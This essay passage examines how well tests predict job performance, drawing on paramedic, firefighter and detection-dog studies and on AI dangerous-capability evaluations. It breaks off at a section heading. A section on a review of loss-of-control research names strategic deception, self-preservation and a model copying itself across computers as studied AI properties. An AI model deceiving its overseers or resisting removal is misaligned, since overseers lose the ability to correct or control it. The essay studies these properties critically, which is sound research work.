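The auditors of the Civil Support Teams noticed the missing laboratory van because the teams were supposed to have one. Most gaps in a test are harder to see. To find them, someone has to describe the job without referring to the test, then compare that description with the test's content.

The usual procedure starts with a job analysis, in which analysts watch people at work, question those who know the job best, and list its tasks. Experts rate each task for how often it comes up and how much depends on it. The designer picks test tasks from the list, experts judge how well they match the actual job tasks, and someone sets a pass mark. If these steps are done well, the employer can argue that a candidate who passed has already done well on a sample of the job. This argument is content evidence, and it doesn't require records of later performance.

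A task can rate low on frequency but high on importance. SA Ambulance Service's *Job Capacity Statement Experienced Paramedic* (2022), which lists the physical demands on paramedics in South Australia, classes pushing as infrequent, at most ten minutes in an eight-hour shift. But it also notes that a paramedic must be able to press down with 45 kg for chest compressions. A test designer who considered only frequency might omit a task on which a patient's life depends. The problem is worse for rescue teams, because they may train for years between building collapses.

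In *Review of methods to identify the critical job-tasks*, Nevola, Lowe and Marston (2019) point out that emergency services have a duty to protect their staff from injury at work. They argue that an employer can legally defend a fitness standard only if it reflects the job's critical tasks.

### A fitness standard for specialist paramedics

In the UK, some paramedics have special training for incidents that are too dangerous for ordinary ambulance crews. They may work at height, in tunnels or in fast water, decontaminate people after a chemical attack, or treat casualties during a terrorist attack. The National Ambulance Resilience Unit, which acts for the regional ambulance services, needed a test of whether a paramedic was fit enough for this work.

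In *A job task analysis to describe the physical demands*, Rue, Rayson and colleagues (2019) began with a focus group of experts, who settled on eleven critical and physically demanding tasks. The researchers wrote a reasonable worst-case scenario for each task and measured the strain on 34 staff who carried out the scenarios. Because they listed only physical tasks, a pass could show that a paramedic is strong enough to drag six people out of a train, but not that the paramedic can choose whom to drag first.

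Siddall, Rayson and colleagues (2021) turned the list into tests in *Development of Physical Employment Standards of Specialist Paramedic Roles*. Paramedics do most of these tasks in teams, but the employer has to judge individuals, so the researchers worked out one person's share. In the underground rescue test, a paramedic crawls 60 metres through a confined passage with a 14 kg bag, drags a 44 kg dummy (half a casualty) 60 metres through a train carriage, and does the circuit three times. In the terrorist attack test, a paramedic wearing 19 kg of ballistic protection completes five circuits of about 900 metres, triaging and dragging casualties. This test took 84 minutes on average.

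An employer would struggle to provide a train carriage, scaffolding and a white-water course for every applicant, so the researchers added eight shorter simulations for a hangar or a swimming pool, and ordinary fitness tests such as a shuttle run. Sixty-two serving paramedics, nine of them women, took part in 2017 and 2019, each doing the tasks of their own roles. For the land tasks, times in the simulations correlated between 0.73 and 0.90 with times in the full reconstructions. The simulated terrorist attack takes about a fifth as long as the reconstruction, and times in the two correlated at 0.85.

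### From the job to a pass mark

Siddall and colleagues wanted the pass mark to reflect the minimum acceptable performance of each task. They averaged three figures: the mean time plus one standard deviation, which about five-sixths of the sample would beat; the slowest time experienced instructors thought acceptable; and the slowest time the paramedics themselves thought acceptable. For the terrorist attack task, the first figure is 97 minutes and the resulting standard is 108 minutes, so the other two must have averaged about 113.

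None of these figures is based on how long a casualty can wait. The paramedics also heard their own times before they answered, and the question asked them to bear in mind their own level of fitness, which invites people to set the standard at a level they could meet. The instructors each had at least 15 years' experience and no such stake in the answer. The figures are a careful account of what this workforce considers acceptable, which may or may not be what the job requires.

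A paramedic who takes only the short simulation needs a separate pass mark. The researchers derived it from a regression line linking simulation times to reconstruction times, and because the prediction is uncertain, they offered the employer three options. For the terrorist attack, the options are 18 minutes 24 seconds, 18 minutes 49 seconds, and 19 minutes 7 seconds. Judging by the published regression figures, a paramedic who just meets the strictest mark has roughly a 90 per cent chance of finishing the reconstruction within 108 minutes, compared with roughly 70 per cent for one who just meets the most lenient.

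A stricter cut-score gives an employer more certainty but fails more capable people. In the simulated recovery of contaminated casualties, the strictest cut-score is 17 minutes 30 seconds, 12 seconds slower than the sample's average. If times were spread evenly around that average, nearly half of these serving paramedics would have failed. Yet on the full reconstruction, their average time was more than two minutes faster than the standard required. The researchers had not tested the cut-scores on a new sample or checked whether a person would get the same time twice.

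### What the tests leave out and what they add

Rescue from rubble was one of the eleven critical tasks, but no test covers it. Siddall and colleagues tried a reconstruction and dropped it because they could not capture the real task's demands or replicate it adequately. That was reasonable, but passing the tests now gives no direct information about whether someone can do a task the experts called critical. This is a clear case of what Messick called construct underrepresentation.

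Rescuers in fast water save effort by reading the current. A pool has no current, so a pool test leaves out this skill. Swimming 25 metres in a pool against the drag of a small parachute correlated only 0.47 with performance in the swift-water rescue.

The medicine ball throw has the opposite fault, because the score depends partly on something the job doesn't need. The researchers couldn't simulate a long climb in a hangar, and among the fitness tests the throw best predicted rescue times at height, with a correlation of 0.64 between longer throws and faster rescues. Squaring that gives 0.41, so more than half of the variation in throws is unrelated to the variation in rescue times. Some of this unrelated variation is presumably noise, and some is throwing technique, which doesn't help anyone climb a ladder. A good climber who throws 4.2 metres would still miss the strictest cut-score of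 4.3.

Tests that copy the job's movements may predict job performance better than tests that don't. *The Use of Fitness Testing to Predict Occupational Performance in Tactical Personnel*, a review of research on police, firefighters and soldiers, includes an Australian study in which lifting a box onto a platform correlated with all four simulated army tasks. Push-ups and pull-ups had a reported correlation with only one of the tasks, building a bridge.

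### When the job is an attack

People who design dangerous-capability evaluations can't convene a focus group of experienced bioterrorists, so they use a threat model, which describes who might do what harm and by which steps. These steps take the place of the job's tasks.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) proposes collecting representative attack chains and then looking for the bottlenecks, where help from a model would matter most. For the paper, experts estimated the relative cost of each phase in past attacks. These estimates work like the importance ratings in a job analysis. If one stage takes up 30 days of a 40-day attack, a model that halves that stage saves 15 days, which is more than the 10 days saved by a model that makes every other stage instant.

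*ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biological tests for AI agents, gives similar advice. Designers should draw threat models from past attempts at bioterrorism as well as from new technology, match the test tasks to steps on the pathway to harm, and specify which humans the model is compared with. But past attempts are a weak basis for a list of tasks, and an attacker with a capable model may not follow the same methods. Attackers also have no reason to correct a threat model, whereas paramedics will point out any part of their job that an analyst forgets.

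The same advice calls for quick tests that need no manual scoring and reveal little hazardous information. Both aims are sensible, but they encourage designers to focus on the steps that are easiest to test. A computer can mark multiple-choice questions on virology in seconds, whereas growing an agent and keeping it alive require materials, equipment and practical skill. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) links its test of hazardous biological knowledge mainly to the ideation and design phases. *BioTIER* (2026) describes existing biosecurity benchmarks as often small or narrow, although it also introduces a new one.

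The untested steps can change the conclusion. In a hypothetical attack with five independent steps, tests show that a person helped by the model succeeds at each of three steps 90 per cent of the time. If the other two steps go equally well, the attack succeeds 59 per cent of the time. If they each succeed 5 per cent of the time, it succeeds less than once in 500 attempts. Testing only these three steps would give the same result in both cases. It would also miss a model that mainly helped with the untested steps.

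Pass marks are even harder to derive from a threat model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a criterion from the developer xAI that allows a model to be deployed if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries in an internal benchmark on biology and chemistry. The paramedics' standard had faults, but it started from a task, whereas it is hard to say which step of an attack becomes impracticable at 1 in 20. If every attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one. The criterion also measures how often the model answers rather than what it knows.

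### The content of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) compared the content of AI benchmarks in general with their purpose. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 2,189. A language model cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each benchmark, the reviewers answered a fixed list of questions about what its designers wanted to measure, which tasks they chose, how they scored them and what they claimed.

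| What the designers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Took tasks only from readily available datasets | 12.3% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Even where designers gave a definition, 47.8 per cent of the definitions concerned something contested, such as harmlessness. This makes coverage as hard to judge as it was for the Civil Support Teams, whose mission was disputed. An artificial task can measure a narrow skill well, but the small share of real-world tasks makes claims about practical work harder to support.

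Bean and colleagues found the same two faults in language-model benchmarks as in the paramedics' tests. Of the benchmarks, 21.1 per cent require answers in a specific format that can be difficult in itself, so a model may know the answer but lose the mark because of a misplaced bracket. Other benchmarks reuse questions from school competitions that ban calculators and so use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good score on these questions therefore doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

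Their worked example is GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems. They consider it generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school maths, but are more doubtful when people treat the score as a measure of logical reasoning, which is a broader claim based on the same questions.

Most of the benchmarks had a single main reviewer. When a second reviewer repeated the work on 46 of them, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The survey also left out tests that companies release without peer review, which probably include many of the dangerous-capability evaluations that developers rely on.

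### Nineteen studies of loss of control

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, applied a similar check to research on loss of control, which they define as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer an AI system's behaviour. They used published threat models to identify eight properties that would contribute to it, including strategic deception, self-preservation and a model's ability to copy itself to other computers. They then chose 19 studies of these properties, which made 25 pairs of study and property because some studies covered more than one.

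Three of the six authors separately rated every pair for construct, content and external validity, and the majority decided. The final ratings were:

| Kind of validity | Reasonable | Proceed with caution | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Content | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| External | 0 | 24 | 1 |

No study did well on external validity. Several put a model in an artificial crisis or gave it strong hints about its goals, so it is unclear how often the same behaviour would appear in ordinary use. The only pair with two "reasonable" ratings came from a study in which models failed tests of situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what they are and of their circumstances. Uuk and colleagues called loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which is their grade for the evidence and not an estimate of how likely the event is.

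They also argue that high external validity may be unattainable for the most dangerous properties under responsible research practices. The most realistic test of whether a model would copy itself across the internet and resist removal is to give it the chance, which no responsible laboratory should do. Weak evidence would then reflect a limit on what researchers may do and would not show that the model lacks the ability.

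This argument seems right about the most realistic tests, but it justifies only part of the result. To earn a "reasonable" rating for external validity, a study also needed several families of models, varied prompts, and some check on whether the outcome could change if the models recognized the test. Researchers can do all of that safely. We also can't conclude from the argument what the missing experiments would have found.

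The review has weaknesses, most of which its authors acknowledge. They chose influential studies, which tend to report striking results, instead of searching systematically. The systems date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the authors say these are a generation behind the most capable models. AI models suggested possible weaknesses in each study, and no strict rule kept the raters from seeing those suggestions before scoring.

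The raters agreed unanimously on 60 per cent of the 75 scores. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.24, but kappa tends to be low when most ratings fall in one category, as 79 per cent did here. A measure designed for lopsided ratings gave 0.67. The raters evidently agreed that nearly everything called for caution. This is informative about the field but does little to distinguish one study from another. With stricter scoring, the evidence on six of the eight properties would count as speculative.

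### Resemblance and performance

All of this evidence relies on people judging that a test is similar enough to the job, and those judgments can be wrong. Climbing out of a swimming pool looks like climbing into an inflatable boat from the water, but it predicted the paramedics' boarding times poorly, with correlations of 0.38 for a low pool edge and 0.28 for a higher one. Aerobic capacity, estimated from a shuttle run on tarmac, was a better predictor even though the run looks less like boarding, with a correlation of 0.78 with faster boarding.

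Siddall and colleagues called the result illogical and suspected that fitness was a proxy for something else in a task that depends mainly on skill. They may be right, since the figure comes from at most 25 people and might not hold in a new sample. The participants' ratings of similarity had some value too, as they rated most of the land simulations closer to the real tasks than the low pool exit, and the land simulations did predict better. But even those good correlations are with reconstructions, so it is still a matter of judgment whether a fast time in a hangar means a casualty would be reached in time during an attack.

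For some missions, expert judgment of a test's content may be the best evidence available. Uuk and colleagues left criterion validity out of their ratings because there is no accepted measure of properties such as strategic deception to compare a test with. Without expert judgment, officials would still lack such a measure, and they would have to decide using a test whose content nobody had examined.

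Expert judgment is also more reliable for identifying what a test omits than for deciding whether the remaining tasks are enough. An expert can establish that a fitness test contains no rubble rescue without predicting anything, but the claim that the other tasks are enough is a prediction. Where a task can be reconstructed, employers could check how well their experts make such predictions by asking them, before anyone runs the reconstruction, which simple tests will correlate best with performance in it. Experts who predict well for tunnels and vehicles can be trusted somewhat more about rubble.

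## Test scores and later job performance

The most direct way to check an expert's opinion of a test is to see how well the people who took it later do the job. In a predictive study, researchers test every applicant, hide the scores from anyone who hires or supervises the applicants, and measure their job performance a year or more later. The correlation between the scores and job performance is the test's validity coefficient.

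These coefficients tend to look small. At 0.25, differences in scores account for about 6 per cent of the variation in performance (0.25 squared). If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, 58 per cent of people with above-average scores will also perform above average, compared with 50 per cent for a test unrelated to performance. At 0.50 the figure is 67 per cent. An employer who hires hundreds of people can gain a lot from that advantage, but it is less help to a duty officer with one team to send.

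Employers seldom run the full study, because they would have to hire people with bad scores. Some use the test to hire and follow up those who passed. Most test the staff they already have and compare the scores with current ratings, which gives a concurrent coefficient. Neither design includes applicants who weren't hired.

### Two corrections

Supervisors' ratings are the usual measure of job performance, and two supervisors often disagree about the same employee. Random error in the ratings weakens their correlation with test scores, so psychologists divide the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. They commonly assume a reliability of 0.60, which raises the correlation by 29 per cent, or 0.52, which raises it by 39 per cent. The result estimates how well the test would predict a perfectly consistent rating. The correction does not account for ratings that consistently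 reflect the wrong thing, such as how likeable somebody is.

The other correction deals with range restriction. If an employer hires only high scorers, the scores of the people it can observe are bunched together, and a bunched set of scores predicts less than the full set would. Suppose the correlation among those hired is 0.25, and the spread of scores (the standard deviation) is 1.5 times as wide among all applicants. The corrected figure comes from this formula, where *r* is the observed correlation and *U* the ratio of the two spreads:

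*r* corrected = *rU* / √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1))

If both measures are scaled so that their standard deviation among those hired is 1, one extra point on the test goes with 0.25 extra points of performance. The variation in performance unrelated to the test is then 1 − 0.25², or 0.9375. If the standard deviation of test scores rises to 1.5, the variation that goes with the test grows to (0.25 × 1.5)², or 0.1406, while the unrelated variation stays the same. The test's share of the total is then 0.1406 / 1.0781, about 13 per cent, and the correlation, which is the square root of that share, rises from 0.25 to 0.36.

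Correcting a correlation for range restriction assumes that scores relate to performance in the same way among the people the employer turned away, which nobody can check because they never did the job. The correction raises the estimate but makes it less precise. With 75 people, an observed correlation of 0.25 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.45. After correction, the interval runs from 0.04 to 0.60.

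### How far to correct for missing applicants

In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that psychologists had been making the correction for range restriction far too large, including in their own earlier research. Meta-analyses pool the results of many studies but usually lack the applicants' spread of scores for most of them. Psychologists took *U* from the few studies that reported it and applied it to all of them.

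But those few are predictive studies, where the employer may have selected people on the test itself. Hiring the top half of applicants on a test cuts the spread of their scores to 0.60 of its original size, which makes *U* 1.67. In a concurrent study, the employer chose its staff some other way, perhaps by interview, so the spread of test scores shrinks only to the extent that the interview and the test correlate. If the correlation is 0.50 and the employer took the top 30 per cent, the spread is still 0.90 of what it was. Sackett and colleagues found no pair of common selection methods with a correlation much above 0.50.

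Some meta-analysts had estimated *U* from hiring rates, as if employers had hired on the test alone. At 174 American colleges, the same method would overestimate *U* for the SAT, the entrance test. The average offer rate of 62 per cent would imply a *U* of 1.54, but the actual average was 1.2.

The best-known estimate of the correlation between tests of general cognitive ability and job performance had been 0.51. The observed correlation was 0.28. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised it to 0.36, and then correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51. About 80 per cent of the underlying studies were concurrent, meaning they tested people already in the job, and in the others the employers had not seen the scores. Sackett and colleagues dropped the range correction, added other data, and got 0.31.

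Of these tests, work samples, in which a candidate does part of the job, are the most similar to a rescue exercise. In a 2005 meta-analysis of work samples, 98 per cent of the studies were concurrent, so by this argument they need almost no correction for range restriction. The revised validity estimates for the selection methods that had ranked highest are mostly 0.10 to 0.20 lower than the old ones.

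*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) disputed the case for leaving concurrent studies uncorrected for range restriction. Other critics replied that leaving them uncorrected lowers the estimate for ability tests, as does pooling jobs of very different complexity. They have a point about complexity, because the old estimate came from jobs of medium complexity and the new one covers all jobs. Part of the drop therefore has nothing to do with range restriction.

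Sackett and colleagues prefer to apply no correction, which probably gives a slight underestimate, rather than risk a large overestimate. This seems right when nobody knows how widely the applicants' scores varied. Even with the most extreme restriction they consider plausible for such studies, the correction would raise the correlation by little more than a tenth. Uncorrected correlations are also lower in newer data. Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2023), in *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability*, pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found an average observed correlation of 0.16 between ability tests and job performance.

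Under their argument, the correction is still valid when a test decided who got the job. Rescue teams are selected this way, but a researcher would need the failed teams' scores to make the correction, and INSARAG's published figures omit those scores.

### Firefighters

The longest study close to emergency work is Henderson's *Predicting Long-term Firefighter Performance From Cognitive And Physical Ability Measures* (2010), which followed one class from an American fire academy for 23 years, starting with their entrance tests. *The Prediction of Training Proficiency in Firefighters* (Berges, Fernández-del-Río and Ramos-Villagrasa, 2018) gives his results in detail. The 74 recruits had taken a 120-question written exam, strength and endurance tests, and two timed simulations. In one they dragged a hose and handled a ladder, and in the other they dragged a sack through a low, narrow space.

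These are the correlations with later measures of the same firefighters, before any correction:

| Later measure | Written exam | Physical tests |
|---|---|---|
| Officers' ratings of knowledge and judgment, 1992 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Officers' ratings of strength and endurance, 1992 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Nominations to an elite squad, 2006 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Composite of the main measures, 1992–2006 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

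These figures are remarkably high for tests taken so long before. It is also encouraging that each kind of test best predicts the ratings it should. Henderson suspected a halo effect, in which an officer's general opinion of a firefighter influences every rating. Without one, it is hard to explain why a written exam would predict strength ratings at 0.30. Elite-squad nominations probably depend on reputation too.

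After correction, the two composite figures become 0.70 and 0.57, and Henderson reports 0.86 for the exam and physical tests combined. A correlation of 0.86 would leave only about a quarter of the variation in performance for everything else in a career. Berges and colleagues report that Henderson attributed the high correlations to very reliable criteria and little range restriction. This explanation fits the observed figures better than the corrected ones, because under those conditions there should be little to correct, yet the correction raises 0.47 by about half. The sample was also only 74 people, or fewer if some had left by then, so the true correlation behind the observed 0.47 could easily be 0.3 or 0.6.

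Larger collections of data give lower figures. Berges and colleagues summarise a 1999 meta-analysis by Barrett and colleagues, in which cognitive tests correlated 0.20 with firefighters' job performance, mechanical tests 0.26, and tests combining the two 0.28. Corrections doubled all three. Cognitive tests correlated 0.50 with training results before correction. They predict performance at the academy better than performance on the job, perhaps because academy exams resemble entrance exams.

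Berges and colleagues used training results as the criterion in a study of a Spanish fire service, where 639 people applied and 44 got through every stage. The service had selected applicants on the tests under study, so a correction for range restriction was appropriate. The corrected coefficients, all based on the academy results of those 44 trainees, were 0.57 for cognitive ability, 0.55 for job knowledge and 0.49 for the physical tests.

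*Validation of the Firefighter Recruitment and Selection Programme* (Wright and O'Driscoll, 2009) reports a less favourable result for the New Zealand Fire Service. The researchers collected the selection scores of 75 recruits in four intakes. Trainers rated the recruits at the end of the training course, and station officers rated them 6 and 12 months after they started work. The researchers estimated how strongly each test predicted the total rating with the other tests held constant. These estimates are regression coefficients, not correlations, but a value near zero likewise means that the score adds little.

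| Selection test | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Application form | 0.32 |
| Abstract reasoning test | 0.28 |
| Interview | 0.27 |
| Physical test | 0.10 |
| Self-assessment | 0.10 |
| Numerical test | 0.06 |
| Practical assessment course | 0.03 |
| Verbal test | 0.01 |

Only the top three values differ from zero by more than chance would readily explain. The practical course barely predicted later job performance, although it looked more like firefighting than any other part of the process.

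Range restriction is an obvious possible explanation. On the physical test, 89.3 per cent of the recruits scored between 23 and 25 out of 25, so most scores varied too little to reflect any differences in performance. Scores on the practical course were bunched too. The lowest score among the recruits hired was 16, so the fire service can't use the study to determine how a recruit who scored 12 would have done.

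The rating form used as the criterion probably contributed as well. Of its 34 items, nine concern drive and motivation, nine teamwork, eight problem solving, five communication and only three physical fitness. One of the communication items is about how easily the firefighter uses programs such as Microsoft Word. The form may describe an ordinary year at a fire station quite well, but it is a poor measure of who could carry somebody down a burning staircase, which a new recruit may never have to do in the first 12 months.

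Wright and O'Driscoll recommended keeping both tests, for completeness and to show candidates what the job involves. Keeping them as a minimum standard makes sense, since a test can screen out people who couldn't do the work at all and still fail to rank those who can. But whether it screens out the right people has to be judged from the content of the job. Fitness did show some relation to the outcome where trainees could fail. In *Exploring predictive ability of fitness test data relative to fire academy graduation* (2022), the best fitness measures ranked a graduate above a non-graduate about 71 to 75 per cent of the time (an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.71 to 0.75), compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

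### Dogs tested before service

Dog programmes can produce predictive studies faster than fire services can, because they test many puppies and know within about a year which ones succeeded. They usually record whether a dog succeeded in the programme. Blinded trials separately test whether working dogs find hidden explosives.

*Validation of a Behavior Test for Predicting Puppies' Suitability as Detection Dogs* (Lazarowski, Rogers and colleagues, 2021) describes 60 puppies tested at Auburn University in Alabama at 3, 5 and 11 months and again after training. The tests covered searching, reactions to startling objects and noises, and a walk through busy streets. Customers eventually bought 23 of the dogs for detection work, and the university kept five for breeding. Dogs that had recovered quickly from a fright at three months were more likely to be among these 28. The combined scores for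 searching and interest in rewards did not predict selection at any age, although a few single items did.

Searching ability presumably matters in a search dog, but these dogs may have differed too little in it for the score to predict anything. The programme had bred them for this ability, and 26 of the 32 rejected dogs went on to do scent work in the university's own laboratory, so most of them evidently could search. The dogs differed more in nerve, and nervousness was the main reason for rejection. The same test might give the opposite result among calm dogs with a mediocre sense of smell.

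A larger study of the same programme, *Behavioral components define operational suitability metric for detection dog success* (Zheng, Lazarowski and colleagues, 2026), has a problem with its criterion, because it counted a dog as "operationally capable" if a client bought and kept it or the programme kept it to breed from. The study used records of 304 dogs, of which 62.5 per cent met this criterion. A trainer's overall score at 12 months, from 1 to 5, predicted the outcome with 74.3 per cent accuracy. Calling every dog capable would have been right 62.5 per cent of the time, so the score improved accuracy by only 11.8 percentage points.

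Trainers may also influence the outcome they are predicting, since staff choose which dogs to show to clients. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that several independent clients made the purchases. They also built a formula that closely reproduced the trainers' score from five of the individual test scores, but it predicted the outcome with only 61.7 per cent accuracy. Either the trainers had noticed something about the dogs that the individual scores didn't capture, or their opinions helped to decide which dogs were sold, and the data don't show which.

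Unlike the other studies here, MacLean and Hare (2018), in *Enhanced Selection of Assistance and Explosive Detection Dogs Using Cognitive Measures*, tested their predictions on new animals. They gave candidate assistance dogs 25 problem-solving tasks, picked the 11 most promising measures, and fitted statistical models to the results of 111 dogs. The best models had an AUC of 0.76 on held-back portions of the same data. On 121 new dogs, the best models had an AUC of about 0.60. They correctly predicted the outcomes of 68 to 74 per cent of the new dogs, but 77 per cent of these dogs graduated, so predicting that every dog would graduate would have been more accurate. For the quarter of dogs that the models rated highest, the predictions were right 86 per cent of the time on average.

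MacLean and Hare also studied dogs that search for explosives. The company that trained them had no single definition of success, so the researchers built one from weekly training logs, surveys and evaluations after deployment. Eight tasks looked promising in a first sample of 222 dogs. In a second sample of 90, only two of them, a memory task and following a pointing arm, clearly predicted performance in the same direction as before, and both relations were weak. The second sample had no deployment records, which may explain some of the failures. Picking the best of many measures and reporting how well they fit the same data nearly always makes a test look more predictive than it is, so a coefficient from one small sample deserves some suspicion.

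### Comparing experienced people with beginners

When nobody has recorded later performance, researchers can check whether people they expect to be good at the job score higher than people they expect not to be. This known-groups design is quick because both groups already exist.

The US Air Force flies seriously ill and wounded patients home in the care of physicians, nurses and respiratory therapists. Before deploying, these clinicians take a course that uses realistic simulations to train them and judge whether they are ready. *Relevance of Deployment Experience and Clinical Practice Characteristics* (2022) covers 2,723 student surveys from 2006 to 2020. About a quarter of the students had deployed before. They were clearly more likely to pass, even after the researchers adjusted for specialty, length of practice and other differences, while having taken the course before had no effect.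 The researchers considered these results consistent with the simulation being valid.

The lack of any benefit from repeating the course makes simple rehearsal a less likely explanation for the difference between people who have deployed and beginners. But the design has a gap that a predictive study would not have. People who have deployed differ from beginners in many ways, including their familiarity with the equipment, their confidence and the fact that somebody once judged them fit to go. Any of these could raise their scores even if the simulation doesn't measure who keeps patients alive. A difference between the groups is also little evidence that the test can distinguish people within a group, which a commander choosing between two beginners needs it to do.

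Students with more than 15 years in clinical practice, however, had 47 per cent lower odds of passing than those with 5 to 15 years. If 92 per cent of those with 5 to 15 years passed, about 86 per cent of the most senior group would have. Perhaps senior clinicians do less hands-on work, or recent training helps in the simulation. Experience predicted success or failure depending on which kind was counted, so the choice of "known" group matters a great deal.

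The design is more useful for finding a bad test than for confirming a good one. If rescue teams that had responded to several earthquakes scored no better than new teams, INSARAG would have good reason to doubt its exercise.

### From a pass to a probability

A correlation describes a whole group, but the duty officer wants to know how likely it is that the team that has just passed is able to perform its mission. The earlier table gave such probabilities for the case where half of all units are able. If instead 60 per cent of the teams that take an exercise are able, and 90 per cent of able teams and 50 per cent of unable teams pass, then out of 100 teams, 54 of the 60 able teams and 20 of the 40 unable teams pass. So 54 of the 74 teams that pass, or 73 per cent, are able.

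A pass raises the officer's estimate that a team is able from 60 to 73 per cent. A failure is more informative because it lowers the estimate to 23 per cent, since only 6 of the 26 teams that fail are able. The correlation between passing and being able is about 0.45 in this example, close to what Henderson observed for the written exam over 20 years. That is a very good coefficient by the standards of personnel testing, but more than a quarter of the certified teams still can't do the job.

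The chance that a team that passes is able also depends on which teams take the exercise. With the same pass rates, that chance is 31 per cent if only 20 per cent of the teams are able, and 94 per cent if 90 per cent are. A certifying body that persuades weak teams to wait until they are ready will therefore issue more trustworthy certificates without changing the exercise. INSARAG's mentors and portfolio of evidence may help to keep some weak teams from taking the exercise too early.

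A second exercise helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. A team that passed both would then have an 83 per cent chance of being able to perform its mission. But if unable teams pass because the scenarios are always easy in the same way, those that passed once will pass again, and the second certificate adds no evidence that they are able.

All three inputs are hard to obtain, because someone would have to find out which certified teams cannot perform their mission and also observe the teams that failed certification at work.

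### How little a few trials prove

Suppose instead that the officer has only this team's own results. The team's true success rate, *p*, is the share of exercises of this kind that it would pass in the long run. At 95 per cent confidence, the usual lower bound on *p* is the smallest value that gives at least a 5 per cent chance of a result this good. The chance of passing one exercise is *p*, so after a single pass the lower bound is 5 per cent, which means the result is compatible with a team that fails 19 times out of 20.

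The chance of *n* passes in a row is *pⁿ*, and the bound is the value of *p* at which this equals 0.05. To show a success rate of at least 90 per cent, the team needs enough passes in a row for 0.9*ⁿ* to fall to 0.05 or below. At 28 passes it is 0.052 and at 29 it is 0.047, so the team needs 29. If it fails one exercise, it needs 46 exercises in total.

The same reasoning gives an upper bound when every attempt fails. The chance of ten failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which equals 0.05 when *p* is about 0.26. A unit that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of about 26 per cent.

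| Trials with the same result | All passes: true rate could be as low as | All failures: true rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 29 | 90% | 10% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |

The column for failures applies when evaluators want to show that an AI model lacks a dangerous ability. The model must fail 299 times without a success to bring the bound on its success rate down to 1 per cent. Evaluators can run a model 299 times on many computer tasks, at a cost, but a rescue team that took one classification exercise every five years would need 140 years to complete 29.

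The 5 per cent bound after one pass and the 73 per cent in the earlier example measure different things. The 73 per cent depends on knowing how many teams are able and how often able and unable teams pass. The bound uses only the team's single result, and it is the worst rate that the result can't rule out, which is rarely the most likely one. An officer who knows that the team trains hard and has good equipment should use that knowledge too, since the bound shows only how little confidence can come from the exercise alone.

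Both bounds assume that the trials are independent and representative of the mission. A 36-hour exercise may contain a dozen rescues, but the team does them all on the same site, in the same weather, after the same night's sleep, so they count for fewer than a dozen independent trials. Ten runs of a model with the same prompt on the same problem are not independent either, because a better prompt might have changed all ten results. If the trials are easier than the mission, the calculation only bounds the team's success at easier rescues.

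### From individuals to teams

Nearly all the studies above scored individuals, but the officer sends a team. A correlation among individuals shows that better scorers tend to become better-rated firefighters, not that a crew of good scorers will work well together. That also depends on who gives the orders, whether members tell each other what they have seen, and whether they have trained together.

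How individual abilities combine into team performance also depends on the task. If all six members of a team must do their part correctly, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of doing so, the team succeeds 74 per cent of the time. If only one of the six has to hear a faint tapping under the rubble, and each has an independent 40 per cent chance of hearing it, the team has a 95 per cent chance. The average individual score would overstate the team's chance of success in the first case and understate it in the second.

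The Air Force course passed or failed each student individually, although patients in flight depend on the whole team. The pass rates were 92.7 per cent for physicians, 90.6 per cent for nurses and 85.6 per cent for respiratory therapists. If each team had one of each and their results were independent, all three members would pass in 72 per cent of teams. If failures tended to occur in the same teams, the figure could be as high as 86 per cent. Some students may also have passed because a capable colleague covered for them, and they might then deploy with somebody else. The same problem arises with dogs, because a client buys a dog that has worked with Auburn's trainers and pairs it with a new handler.

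There are too few teams to estimate precisely how well team scores correlate with team performance. Even if all 56 of INSARAG's classified teams had gone to earthquakes and had their work rated fairly, a correlation of 0.25 between those ratings and their exercise scores would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from just below zero to 0.48. Researchers who study countries' preparedness for epidemics have a similar shortage of cases. Those who study AI models have plenty of scores, but mostly only other test scores to correlate them with.

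## Preparedness ratings checked against real emergencies

Governments face the duty officer's problem on a larger scale when they ask whether a country could cope with an epidemic. By the end of 2019 they had two preparedness ratings to consult, and within months COVID-19 had reached nearly every rated country. Unlike rescue teams that fail their tests and are not sent out, countries with low ratings also had to respond, so comparing ratings with outcomes avoids the worst of the range restriction that weakened the firefighter studies. The comparison has other problems, mostly about how to count deaths.

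### What the two ratings record

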